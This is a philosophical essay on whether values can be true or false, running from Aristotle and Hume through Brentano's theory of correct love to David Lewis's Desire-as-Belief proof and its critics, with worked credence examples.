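# Whether Values Can Be True or False, and Why a Mistaken One May Go Unnoticed for Generations

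## What it would mean for a value to be true or false

A value is something that a person or society treats as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, and uses to guide choices. Many people value honesty, wealth, family honour or national independence. Philosophers have long asked whether a value can be right or wrong in the way that a belief can be true or false. The question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. It is also a historical question, because whole societies have lived by values that their descendants came to regard as terrible mistakes, sometimes centuries later. It is not obvious whether the descendants had discovered anything and, if so, what.

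A man who prizes wealth above his friends moves to another city for a higher salary, misses two weddings and a funeral, and lets the friendships lapse. If something has gone wrong, the fault may lie in his beliefs about what wealth brings, such as his expectation that money will keep him safe and in company when he is old. It may lie in his judgment that wealth is the best thing a person can have. A value judgment like this is a claim that something is good or bad, which he can state, defend and withdraw. Or the fault may lie in his valuing itself, the settled pull towards money that decides what he does when he has to choose between money and a friend. Judgment and valuing usually go together, but a man can sincerely tell his sister that friends matter more than money and still keep choosing money.

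If a man values wealth because he believes it will bring security, wealth is an instrumental value for him, and he should stop valuing it if he stops believing this. A fundamental value is one that he does not hold for the sake of any other. A rough test is to imagine him learning that money will not make him safe. If he would then stop valuing wealth, the value is instrumental. People are often unsure how their own values would fare under this test, and a man who began saving because he feared poverty may still be saving when he is no longer at risk of it.

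### Aristotle's comparison and Hume's denial

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC) that "what affirmation and negation are in thinking, pursuit and avoidance are in desire." Pursuing a thing is a way of accepting it, as affirming a statement is. For a choice to be good, he added, the reasoning must be true, the desire must be right, and the desire must pursue what the reasoning asserts. He called the reasoning "true" but the desire "right," so the parallel does not quite amount to calling a desire true.

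The lover of wealth may reason perfectly well. Aristotle described a clever bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he aimed at, which is a great evil. Such a man lacks practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general rather than one part of it, such as health or strength. Aristotle also observed that pleasure and pain distort judgments about what to do, though not judgments about the angles of a triangle, and that a man ruined by them no longer sees the end for which he ought to act. A bad value can therefore last because it damages the judgment a person would need to recognize it as bad.

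Judgment and desire can also conflict. Aristotle described the incontinent man, who judges soundly what he ought to do but pursues the wrong thing anyway.

The comparison draws a parallel in form but does not establish which desires are right. For that, Aristotle relied on his view of the human good. In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano built a theory on a similar parallel, in which loving itself can be correct or incorrect.

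The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that desires cannot be true or false. He called a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. On his view, a belief can be false because it represents the world and may do so inaccurately, whereas a man's anger is simply a fact about him, like his height.

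In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the same work, Hume argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that truth is agreement with either the relations among ideas (as in mathematics) or matters of fact. He held that passions, volitions and actions are complete in themselves and do not stand for anything they could agree or disagree with, so they are neither true nor false, and reason cannot show them to be mistaken.

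Hume allowed two apparent exceptions to his claim that a passion cannot be unreasonable. A passion may rest on belief in something that does not exist, like the fear of a burglar when the cat made the noise. A person may also choose means that will not get him what he wants. Hume's example is a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but tastes bad. A man who wants it is wrong about the taste and may also be wrong about how to reach it, but Hume held that he can make no other error. Once he learns how the fruit tastes, he stops wanting it. Even in these cases, Hume insisted, the judgment is at fault, and people call the passion itself unreasonable only when they speak loosely.

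Hume can therefore explain any mistake in an instrumental value, but his view does not allow for mistakes in fundamental ones. He accepted this, writing that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits to be one's own lesser good. If the lover of wealth knows all the facts, concedes that friendship would be better for him, and still prefers the money, then on Hume's view his preference is not contrary to reason.

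Hume had an explanation for why people feel that they simply *see* that friendship matters. He argued that some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he was right, the feeling of seeing is poor evidence that there is anything to see. Hume also considered the suggestion that a person can make a mistake of right as well as a mistake of fact. He replied that such a mistake presupposes a real right and wrong that exists before anyone judges. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who calls a value mistaken to say what the value ought to have matched.

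The doubtful step is the claim that passions refer to nothing beyond themselves. People are generally angry at someone about something, and the desire for wealth is about wealth.

### Direction of fit

Modern followers of Hume can grant that a desire is about something. They distinguish desires from beliefs by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire moves the agent to change the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this contrast to separate believing, suspecting and expecting from desiring, wishing and hoping.

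*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) begins with the stock illustration of how the two states differ, which comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and it would be silly to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Michael Smith, a contemporary defender of Hume's psychology, developed this into the claim that when a person has a perception that something is not so, his belief that it is so tends to disappear, while his desire that it be so tends to last and disposes him to bring it about.

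This seems to help Hume. If the man who prizes wealth is poor, his poverty gives him something to change, but it doesn't make his desire mistaken. In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law describes as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind the doctrine that no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire. If so, values must consist at least partly of desire, because they guide action, and a desire does not become wrong when the facts fail to match it.

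Sobel and Copp doubt that the metaphor explains anything. They ask what kind of mental state would remove a belief but leave a desire in place. A mere appearance is not enough, since an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry. A contrary belief would be enough, but then the account uses belief to explain belief. Some desires also vanish in the way that only beliefs should. Their example is a fair-weather fan who wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but stops wanting this once the team starts losing. Describing how beliefs and desires *ought* to behave does not help either, because it assumes the difference that the account is meant to explain, between a state that can be true and one that can only be satisfied.

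Sobel and Copp's criticism of direction of fit does not show that desires can be true or false, and they say that desires cannot be. But if their criticism is right, direction of fit restates Hume's view and gives little independent support for it.

The shopping list example also has a simpler limit. It shows that the list is not at fault when the shopper fails to buy butter, but it leaves open whether butter was worth buying. Similarly, a man's poverty cannot show that he is wrong to want wealth, but nobody who thinks him wrong was appealing to his poverty. His critics think that wealth does not deserve the importance he gives it, which would be a different kind of misfit.

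### How far the comparison with belief goes

Evidence bears on instrumental values much as it does on beliefs, because an instrumental value depends on a belief. It is harder to say what counts as evidence against a fundamental value. The rich man may find himself lonely, bored and envious of a poorer brother with a full house, and many people would call this evidence that he had ranked things wrongly. He can answer that he accepts the loneliness for the sake of his wealth. The loneliness counts against his ranking only if someone gives it weight, and giving it weight is already a kind of valuing. Still, a belief that resists evidence is a belief all the same, so such resistance does not separate values from beliefs as sharply as one might think. Sobel and Copp imagine a man called Fred who sees enormous black clouds, agrees that it looks like rain and stubbornly believes that it will stay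 dry.

The comparison with beliefs is weaker when it comes to contradiction. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so a person who notices that he holds both has a reason to give one up. Desires often conflict, and knowing that they do doesn't tend to eliminate either one. A man can want a distant job and also want to stay near his friends without being confused. Values seem to fall somewhere between beliefs and desires. They guide choices, and a single choice cannot follow two opposite rankings, so a man who ranks wealth above friends on Monday and friends above wealth on Tuesday has an inconsistency to resolve, while a man who merely wants both does not.

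People who began with different opinions about the shape of the earth came to agree as measurements accumulated, in large part because of the earth's actual shape. Opinions about values seem to have converged less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) defines descriptive moral relativism as the claim that deep moral disagreements across societies are widespread and much more significant than any agreement, and notes that critics have raised empirical and philosophical objections to it. Agreement about a value would also be weaker evidence of its truth than it seems, since conquest or schooling can produce agreement, so we would want to know whether people came to agree because they had learned something.

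The weather determines whether a belief about the weather is true. If a value can be mistaken, something must also determine whether it is correct, and philosophers have proposed several quite different answers about what that is.

### Standards of correctness

A standard of correctness is what a value must meet to be right under a given theory, just as a belief must be true to be right. A value is mistaken if it fails the standard under discussion.

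| Standard of correctness | What counts as an error | The man who prizes wealth above friends |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-independent moral facts | Valuing a thing more or less than it is really worth | He is wrong if friendship is worth more, even if everyone agrees with him |
| What the agent would want if fully informed | Valuing what one would give up on knowing all the relevant facts | He is wrong if he would choose differently once he knew what each life is like |
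| Coherence with the agent's other values | Holding a value that clashes with the rest of what one values | He is wrong if he also prizes loyalty and betrays it for money |
| Human flourishing | Valuing what makes a human life go badly | He is wrong if his life is a poor one, however content he feels |
| Survival of the group | Holding a value that weakens or ends the group that lives by it | He is wrong if a town of such men could not last |

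The same value can pass one of these tests and fail another. The top row is based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Realism gives the clearest meaning to calling a value judgment false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes two ways of rejecting it, which are to deny that moral properties exist or to accept that they exist but hold that they depend on minds. The lasting difficulty for realists is explaining how we could know moral facts, because people do not agree on what observation would reveal one.

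Full information and coherence both start from the agent's own mind, so Hume's man with the scratched finger is a problem for both. Someone with strange enough desires might be fully informed, perfectly coherent and monstrous. Flourishing depends instead on what kind of creature the agent is. Aristotle remarked that what is healthy or good differs for men and for fishes, while white and straight are always the same, which makes the good relative to a species and not to anyone's opinion. But it is hard to say what flourishing consists in without assuming the values being tested. Survival is probably the easiest standard to measure, but it is the hardest to accept as a standard of *right*, since a group can last a long time by making most of its members miserable.

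The choice of standard also affects how soon anyone could notice a mistake. A person can find a conflict among their own values in an evening of thought. Learning that a way of life makes people miserable may take most of a lifetime, and a value that shrinks a population slightly in each generation could last a century before anyone had the data to show it.

### Error theory and relativism

On two well-known views, to ask which values are true is to ask a badly formed question.

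Error theory is the view that moral claims try to state facts but that none of them is true, because there are no such facts. It goes back to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote in 1977 that values are not part of the fabric of the world. Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019), a set of course notes, contrasts him with A. J. Ayer, who also denied objective values. Ayer thought that saying killing the innocent is wrong amounts to saying "boo!" to it, whereas Mackie thought the same sentence tries to describe a fact and fails. Ayer's view is an early form of expressivism, which holds that value judgments express attitudes and do not at bottom describe facts. This makes it hard to explain how anyone could admit to a moral mistake. The meaning of "error theory" has shifted since Mackie. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* defends its title partly on the grounds that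 philosophical terms often change their meaning after someone coins them.

If Mackie was right, the man who says that wealth is objectively best and the friend who says the same of friendship are equally mistaken.

Mackie's best reason for denying that values are objective is that such values would be very odd things. In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, he observed that the main tradition of European moral philosophy since Plato has taken values to be both objective and prescriptive, meaning that they are part of reality and also direct the conduct of anyone who perceives them. It is hard to think of anything else with both features. The weight of a stone is objective, but learning it doesn't direct anyone's conduct. Mackie's argument is close to Hume's thought that facts alone move nobody, applied against moral facts. A realist can reply that perhaps people can perceive what is good and stay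 unmoved, as Aristotle's incontinent man seems to. That weakens the argument somewhat, but the realist must then explain how a fact that may leave people unmoved can still give them a reason to act.

Mackie granted that people might value things in just the same way whether or not objective values exist. The difference, according to a passage in the quotation collection *J. L. Mackie*, is that something backs up some of people's concerns only if such values exist.

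Relativists call moral judgments true or false, but only relative to a group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the view, the truth or justification of a moral judgment depends on the group's traditions, convictions or practices. "Polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. On this view, we can't say whether the judgment is true without specifying a society, just as we can't say whether it is noon without specifying a place.

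The best reason for relativism is that some disagreements persist despite argument. Mackie used the same observation to argue for moral error theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains. He thought it more likely that moral judgments reflect different ways of life than that some cultures have poorer access to moral facts. On this account, people who live monogamously approve of monogamy because they live that way. Mackie concluded that neither side of such a disagreement states a truth, while a relativist holds that each side's view is true for that side.

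Both inferences are open to question. Different practices may apply the same general principle under different conditions, a reply Mackie discussed. Philosophers also disagree about the nature of morality as stubbornly as societies do about marriage, so an argument from disagreement to the absence of truth may also undermine relativism and error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* has a section on such worries, which it calls over-generalisation and self-defeat.

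According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, critics of relativism complain that without a non-relative standard people have no basis for criticising their own culture's conventions or for calling one society better than another. Relativists typically reply that such judgments need no non-relative foundation. Judgments about the past depend heavily on whose standards count. An appraiser relativist applies the standards of the people making the judgment, so people today may be correct to call a past society's values wrong. An agent relativist applies the standards of the people being judged. On that view, a society whose members all accepted a practice seems safe from the charge, unless the practice conflicted with something else they believed.

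Neither view rules out every entry in the table. An error theorist can accept that a man would give up his devotion to wealth if he knew more, or that a value is slowly destroying the group that holds it, and still deny that either fact makes the value objectively wrong.

### Four questions for actual cases

When someone claims that a real society held, or now holds, a mistaken value, four questions help to pin the claim down.

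1. What was the value, once one separates it from beliefs about facts? Hume thought that a person who errs about facts deserves pity more than blame. If false beliefs explain the whole practice, no fundamental value need have been wrong.
2. Which standard do the critics say it fails? To call a value harmful is one charge and to call it incoherent is another, and evidence for the first may do nothing for the second.
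3. Who bore the cost, and when did it appear? The detection delay is the time between the adoption of a value and the moment when someone sees its cost and traces it to the value. One would expect a long delay where the people who pay have no say in the matter.
4. What exposed it? New facts might do so, or an argument, or the protests of the people who suffered. A change in power or in incentives can also end a practice, and in that case people may have dropped the value without ever learning that it was mistaken.

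## Brentano's proposal that loving can be correct or incorrect

Aristotle compared desire with affirmation, but he had to rely on his view of the human good to say which desires are right. The German philosopher Franz Brentano tried to build ethics on the comparison itself. He set out his theory in a January 1889 lecture to the Vienna Law Society, published in English as *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1902). He was answering the jurist Rudolf von Ihering, who denied that any moral law holds for all people at all times. Brentano agreed with Ihering that nobody is born knowing moral truths. But he pointed out that Pythagoras's theorem is valid for everyone, even though nobody is born knowing it either.

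### Three kinds of mental act

Brentano sorted mental acts into three classes by how they relate to their objects. In a presentation, a person merely has something in mind. In a judgment, the person also accepts or rejects it. Saying "God" expresses the idea of God, while saying "There is a God" also expresses a belief in him. The third class is love and hate, by which Brentano meant every favourable or unfavourable attitude, including liking, hope, sorrow and acts of will.

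Kriegel explains in *Belief-that and Belief-in* that wanting a beer, enjoying it and deciding on it all count as love in Brentano's sense, because each presents the beer as good. Kriegel adds that the goodness lies in the attitude, not in what the attitude is about. A man who loves ice cream regards it favourably, but he need not think it has a property called goodness. Loving is therefore not a kind of judging. According to Olson in *Brentano's Metaethics*, a value judgment is a judgment about loving, so to judge that knowledge is good is to judge that it is correct to love knowledge.

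A person can judge a thing by accepting or rejecting it, and can love or hate it, but merely thinking of it, which Brentano called having a presentation of it, has no opposite. He inferred that presentations are neither right nor wrong, while in each opposed pair one attitude is right and the other wrong. This seems too quick. The opposition between two attitudes may show that they cannot both be correct, but it does not show that either of them is. Olson allows for things that it is correct neither to love nor to hate, such as the number 2. Cesalli and Mulligan's *Marty and Brentano* quotes another passage from 1889 in which Brentano divided everything thinkable into what love fits and what hate fits, which leaves no category for the number 2.

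For Brentano, something is true if it is correct to accept it, and good if it is correct to love it. He was concerned mainly with what is good in itself, so the theory covers the fundamental values that Hume had placed beyond error. One thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it. Brentano did not define the better as what deserves more intense love, because he thought nobody could love a good thing too much. Truth has no counterpart to "better", since one true statement is never truer than another.

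On this theory, a value judgment is true or false, and the valuing itself is correct or incorrect. A man who prizes wealth above his friends may be wrong both in judging that wealth is best and in preferring it. If he comes to believe that friends matter more but still prefers wealth, he has corrected only his judgment.

### Blind and evident love

People love many things that do not deserve it, so loving something does not prove that it deserves to be loved. Brentano's example is a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy and came to want it for its own sake out of habit. To explain how anyone could tell a correct love from one like the miser's, Brentano went back to judgments.

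Brentano distinguished blind judgments from evident ones. A villager makes a blind judgment when he believes that the people across the river are thieves because he has heard it since childhood. He may never have doubted it, but he has no rational answer if someone asks why he believes it. A woman makes an evident judgment when she looks at the sky and judges that she is having an experience of blue. She could be wrong about the sky, but hardly about the experience, and it would be silly to ask her for a reason. Brentano insisted that the difference is not one of confidence, since the villager may be as sure as the woman.

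He thought love divides in the same way. The miser's pleasure in piling up money is a blind impulse, whereas people experience the love of insight as correct. Olson describes how someone could notice this. A person who has just understood a proof, and who loves understanding it for its own sake, imagines hating it instead. Her love feels correct, and the imagined hatred does not. Because she loves the proof as a piece of knowledge, she can conclude that loving knowledge in general is correct. Brentano also imagined another species. If its members disliked our food, we would call the difference a matter of taste, but if they loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would call their love absurd.

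A blind judgment can still be true, and the villager may happen to be right about his neighbours. On Olson's reading, a blind judgment is correct if it agrees with the judgment of someone who judges with evidence. Love could be blind but correct in the same way. A girl who prizes learning only because her parents praised her for reading loves the right thing without seeing why it is right. Brentano thought much decent behaviour began this way. People made themselves agreeable to others for selfish reasons, kept the habit after the reasons were gone, and came to care about other people's welfare.

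### From correct love to fitting attitudes

Brentano sometimes called correct love "fitting", and philosophers now call theories like his fitting-attitude accounts of value. On these accounts, to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude, just as to be admirable is to be a fitting object of admiration. Kriegel (2017), in *Brentano's Philosophical Program*, finds the same pattern in Brentano's treatment of beauty, where the beautiful is what it is fitting to contemplate with delight. A later version, which Olson associates with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, replaces correctness with reasons, so that a thing is good if there are reasons to favour it.

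These accounts leave open whether love is correct because its object is good, or whether calling the object good only means that the love is correct. Brentano's Swiss pupil Anton Marty took the first view. Cesalli and Mulligan report his argument that love can be correct only if something independent of loving and hating makes it so, just as a thing's existence makes it correct to believe in it. Brentano came to deny that things have any such property. He said that calling a thing good means only that whoever loves it is right to do so.

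Hume had asked, in effect, what a mistaken value should have matched. Marty could answer that it should have matched the worth of its object. This gives a clearer standard of correctness than Brentano's mature view does, but it brings back the objective values that Mackie found so odd. Brentano's view is harder to grasp because he still held that loving can be correct, but no longer thought that it had to match anything in the object to be so.

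The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), reviewing *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, called it a far better discussion of the basic principles of ethics than any other he knew, but rejected its main definitions. He argued that a beautiful inanimate object may deserve love without being good in itself. He also argued that "true" cannot mean "rightly believed", because one can sensibly ask whether it is right to believe everything that is true. Brentano could reply that a correct belief may still be a bad thing to have. For example, a patient's belief that he is dying can be correct even if it spoils his last month.

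Moore's other complaint is harder to answer. He took Brentano to suggest that "right" names one quality in belief and another in love, but complained that Brentano had not expressly noticed whether he was doing this. Moore could find only one quality in both. If there is only one, he argued, Brentano's view implies that believing a truth is always good in itself, which Moore thought false. Kriegel notes that Brentano did not take the two kinds of correctness to be exactly the same feature. If so, our familiarity with correct belief helps less in understanding correct love than the analogy first suggests.

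### Correctness and satisfaction

Brentano's idea suggests a reply to the argument from direction of fit, which holds that a desire does not become wrong when the facts fail to match it. In *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects*, Mulligan (2007) distinguishes two ways a desire can succeed, by being satisfied and by being correct. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, at least partly because of the desire. Whether it is correct depends on what it is for. Mulligan holds that a person correctly desires to do something if and only if he ought to do it, correctly values a thing if and only if it is valuable, and correctly admires it if and only if it is admirable.

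A desire can have one kind of success without the other. If a miser wants a chest of gold and gets it, his desire is satisfied but may still be incorrect. A woman who wants to comfort her dying brother, but whose train arrives too late, has a correct desire that is not satisfied. Mulligan thinks that emotions and preferences can be correct but have no conditions of satisfaction, and it is hard to say what would satisfy, for example, admiration for a dead poet.

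Mulligan argues that correctness always has the direction of fit of belief. An attitude is correct because the world is a certain way, even if the attitude also moves a person to change the world. This seems to me a good answer to anyone who argues from direction of fit alone that desires cannot be mistaken. But it does not show that any desire is correct. An error theorist could accept all of Mulligan's formulas and conclude that nothing meets them, because nothing is valuable and there is nothing anyone ought to do.

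Mulligan responds that people are acquainted with values through feeling. He imagines a woman called Maria who sees someone distribute bread unequally among equally needy children. The injustice strikes her, though she may be too weary to feel indignant. He holds that if she really feels the injustice, the situation is unjust. He grants that if nothing has value, Maria only seems to feel it, but he finds it very hard to believe that all such experiences are illusions. Hume's calm passions, which people mistake for conclusions of reason, offer a rival explanation of Maria's experience, and the experience itself doesn't seem to settle which explanation is right.

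### Three objections

People seem to experience incompatible loves as correct. A monk may find it evident that solitude is better than company, while his sister finds the opposite just as evident. Brentano's theory allows for mistakes here because, as Olson says, a person's judgment that his love is correct may itself be incorrect. Either the monk or his sister may have mistaken strong conviction for insight. But looking inward, as Brentano told them to do, cannot show them which of them is mistaken.

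For some cases, Brentano had a more modest reply: nobody has the relevant experience. Some writers rated a single act of noble love above all scientific insight, while Plato and Aristotle leaned towards knowledge. Brentano took their disagreement to confirm that there is no criterion for ranking the two. This is candid, but it means the theory can settle rather little. He was confident that insight is better than error and that joy is better than sadness, unless it is joy in something bad. Societies have rarely divided over either claim, but they have fought over honour, purity and obedience, where the felt mark of correctness is most in dispute.

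The account may also be circular. If a love is correct because its object is good, Brentano has explained goodness by correctness and correctness by goodness. Kriegel defends Brentano's account of truth against a similar charge. He says people grasp what is distinctive about belief by comparing it with their other mental acts, and grasp correctness by the same kind of comparison. A definition that rests on such an experience is not circular. But this reply depends entirely on the experience. Olson thinks the account sheds light on value if people have access to the correctness of their emotions independently of their intuitions about value, which he calls "a very big 'if'". If the monk's sense that his love of solitude is correct is just his opinion that solitude is good, the account is still circular.

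In the last objection, a powerful and evil demon threatens people with severe pain unless they admire him for his own sake. They have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is not admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, and Olson cites *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, as a main discussion of it. It is a problem for Scanlon's version, which defines the good as what we have reason to favour.

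Olson argues that the demon's threat does not refute Brentano's account. The threat makes it correct to love *the act of admiring the demon*, because that act prevents pain, but not to love the demon itself. Similarly, if the demon demanded that people believe two and two make five, they would do well to believe it if they could, but the belief would still be false. This reply relies on taking correctness as basic, so it will do little to satisfy anyone convinced by the circularity objection.

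Unlike demons, threats and rewards are common. If a king executes people who don't revere him, his subjects have good reason to revere him, and over a few generations their reverence may become sincere. The need for safety explains their reverence but has no bearing on whether the king deserves it.

### A society that loves blindly

Brentano told a similar story about the origin of some moral opinions. A strong man subdues weaker people for his own benefit, until obeying him becomes a habit and they feel each command as an inner "you ought". When they disobey, they feel uneasy, like a well-trained dog. A prudent ruler would also issue commands that kept the group together, so some of the resulting rules would agree with correct ones. Brentano therefore thought that a society's unwritten moral code may contain both right and wrong rules. People who live by it may feel equally certain of both,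 and equally guilty when they break either.

If that is how some values arise, unanimous approval is no evidence that a value is correct. An incorrect value also need not cause visible harm, since on this theory the error lies in the loving and not in its results. To expose the error, someone would have to experience the contrary love as correct and notice the difference, and Brentano gave no guarantee that anyone will. He admitted that a good that fails to arouse such a love might as well not exist for our knowledge and our practice. The error could therefore go unnoticed for as long as the society lasts. A society whose blind love happens to be correct may also give it up, because its members cannot say what they would lose.

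Ihering had held that, looking back on the age of cannibalism, we should side with the cannibals against anyone who preached love of neighbour before its time. Brentano thought that the preacher was right even then, and claimed that both philosophical reflection and the success of Christian missionaries had refuted Ihering. The missionaries' success is weak evidence. It shows that people can change what they love, but converts may adopt a new value out of fear or habit, and by Brentano's own standard their new love would then be as blind as the old one.

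## Lewis's proof that desires are not beliefs about the good

Brentano distinguished loving from judging, so he had to explain separately what makes a love correct. A shorter way to conclude that values can be true or false is to suppose that desiring a thing is just believing that it would be good. A desire would then be true or false like any other belief, and a man who wants wealth more than friendship may be mistaken in the same way as if he had got a date wrong.

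The American philosopher David Lewis tried to prove that desires are not beliefs about the good. He published the proof in *Desire as belief* in 1988 and a simpler version in *Desire as belief II* in 1996, and both are in his 1999 collection *Papers in Ethics and Social Philosophy*. He was defending Hume's view that people act to serve their desires in the light of their beliefs.

Lewis began with a case that an opponent might raise. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend of yours, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that his getting the job would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief has overcome your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You would enjoy having Neiss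 as a colleague, and although your desire to appoint the best candidate brings no such enjoyment, it can still move you to act.

If anything that moves a person counts as a desire, Lewis's opponent can hardly deny that you had one. But the opponent can still say that the cold desire is your belief that Meane's appointment would be good. Lewis's proof is about this claim.

### Credence, desirability and learning

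Decision theory uses two sets of numbers to describe a rational person. Her credence in a claim, written C, is her confidence that it is true, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Its desirability, written V, is how much she wants it to be true.

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which the desirability of a claim to a person is the average value of the different ways it might come true, each weighted by how likely they think it is if the claim is true. Suppose a voter thinks that, if Meane gets the job, there is a 0.7 chance that he will write a fine book, which she values at 0.8, and a 0.3 chance that he will drive students away, which she values at 0.1. The desirability of his getting the job is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. Outcomes in which he does not get the job are not counted.

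The theory also includes a rule for learning from evidence. Her credence in X given E is her credence that both are true, divided by her credence in E. Suppose her credence that it will rain is 0.6, and her credence that it will rain and the match will be off is 0.3. Her credence that the match will be off given rain is then 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. If she learns only that it is raining, her credence that the match will be off should become 0.5. Jeffrey added a rule for evidence that shifts a person's credences without making her certain of anything.

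### The proof

Lewis called the opponent's claim the Desire-as-Belief thesis. For each proposition A, it says, there is another proposition, "A is good", such that every rational person satisfies

V(A) = C(A is good).

The second proposition stays the same no matter who considers it or what she later learns. Lewis let desirability run from 0 to 1 so that degrees of desire could equal degrees of belief. The thesis concerns only rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that nobody would need a proof to refute it as a claim about ordinary people, because their desires are often confused.

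The argument starts with a rational person who satisfies the thesis and then learns that A is true.

1. Before she learns it, V(A) = C(A is good).
2. Afterwards, her credence that A is good is what used to be C(A is good, given A). She is still rational, so the desirability of A must now equal this number.
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
4. Therefore C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good).

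Step 3 seems to follow from Jeffrey's average. Williams (2010) explains why in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. The average already uses the person's credences given A, and learning A does not change those. So the average stays the same as long as she values each complete outcome as she did before.

Step 4 requires that the truth of A never be evidence for or against its goodness. A person's credences might meet this requirement, but Lewis showed that they could easily stop meeting it once she learned something else. In the table, A is the claim that Meane gets the job.

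| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the job, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| He gets the job, and this is not good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| He does not get it, but it would be good if he did | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| He does not get it, and it would not be good if he did | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C(A is good) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C(A is good, given A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At first the two sides agree. Her credence that his appointment would be good is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5, and her credence that it would be good given that he gets the job is 0.3 / 0.6, also 0.5. Then she hears that the dean tends to block anyone who might outshine him. She now thinks that if Meane fails to get the job, he was probably the right choice. This moves 0.1 of her credence from the fourth row to the third. C(A is good) rises to 0.6, but the conditional credence stays at 0.5.

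The thesis now requires her to want Meane's appointment to degree 0.6. But its desirability depends only on the outcomes in which he gets the job, and the gossip has changed nothing about those outcomes.

More decisive evidence has a similar effect. In Williams's version, she starts with the same credences and learns that either Meane gets the job or it would be good if he did. This rules out the fourth row, so C(A is good) rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, while the conditional credence stays at 0.5.

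The thesis survives only in trivial cases, such as when the person is already certain that one of the combinations is impossible. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) say that anyone who keeps to the thesis in other cases is "epistemically paralysed", because she can't change her mind according to the normal rules for learning. They add that requiring desire only to be close to belief, or proportional to it, does not help, since the gap between them can be large. Lewis gave up the thesis because he thought the rules for learning were much better supported.

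### The hidden premise

Step 3 is now called Invariance, the assumption that the desirability of A does not change when a person learns that A is true. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this assumption conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using.

On the standard interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A tautology such as "either it will rain or it won't" is no news, so its desirability is fixed, usually at zero. Suppose a woman thinks her son is as likely as not to have survived a shipwreck. She might value the news that he is alive at 10 and the news that he is dead at −10, which average to zero. If her credence that he is alive rises to 0.9, the average, now weighted 9 to 1, must still be zero. His being alive is still 20 points better than his being dead, so the good news is now worth 2 and the bad news −18. Once she is certain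 that he is alive, the desirability of the good news has fallen from 10 to 0 because she came to believe it, which violates Invariance.

Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that each includes a full account of what is good in it. In one, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. Lewis said that this would be good and that he would value it highly, although he was nearly certain that pain is not good. His opinions about what is actually good affect how likely he thinks such a case is, but not how he values it. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this defence relies on possibilities that include facts about their own goodness. A person can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good.

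I think this reply is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what desirability measures. The mother does not love her son less once she knows that he is alive, and Bradley and Stefánsson accept that her ranking of outcomes need not change. If desirability measures the worth of outcomes on a fixed scale, as it does in Williams's derivation, Invariance holds and the proof works. If it measures how welcome the news would be, Invariance fails, but the thesis then has the strange consequence that the mother's credence that her son's survival is good must drop to the neutral point as soon as she is sure that he survived. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this too reflects only the choice of scale, but few people who think that survival is good would describe their view that way.

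### More than two levels of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson have their own argument against Lewis's original thesis, and it doesn't use Invariance. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. You are almost certain, say to degree 0.95, that it would be good if Ann survived, and you think the same about Bob. You also think it about twice as desirable that both survive as that only one does. By the thesis, the desirability of Ann's survival is 0.95, so the desirability of both surviving should be about 1.9. But the thesis also requires that desirability to equal your credence that it would be good if both survived, and no credence can exceed 1.

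If six friends are in the water, your credence that it would be good for any particular one to survive could be no higher than 1/6. The thesis goes wrong by treating goodness as all or nothing. You can be almost certain that two outcomes are good and still think one of them much better.

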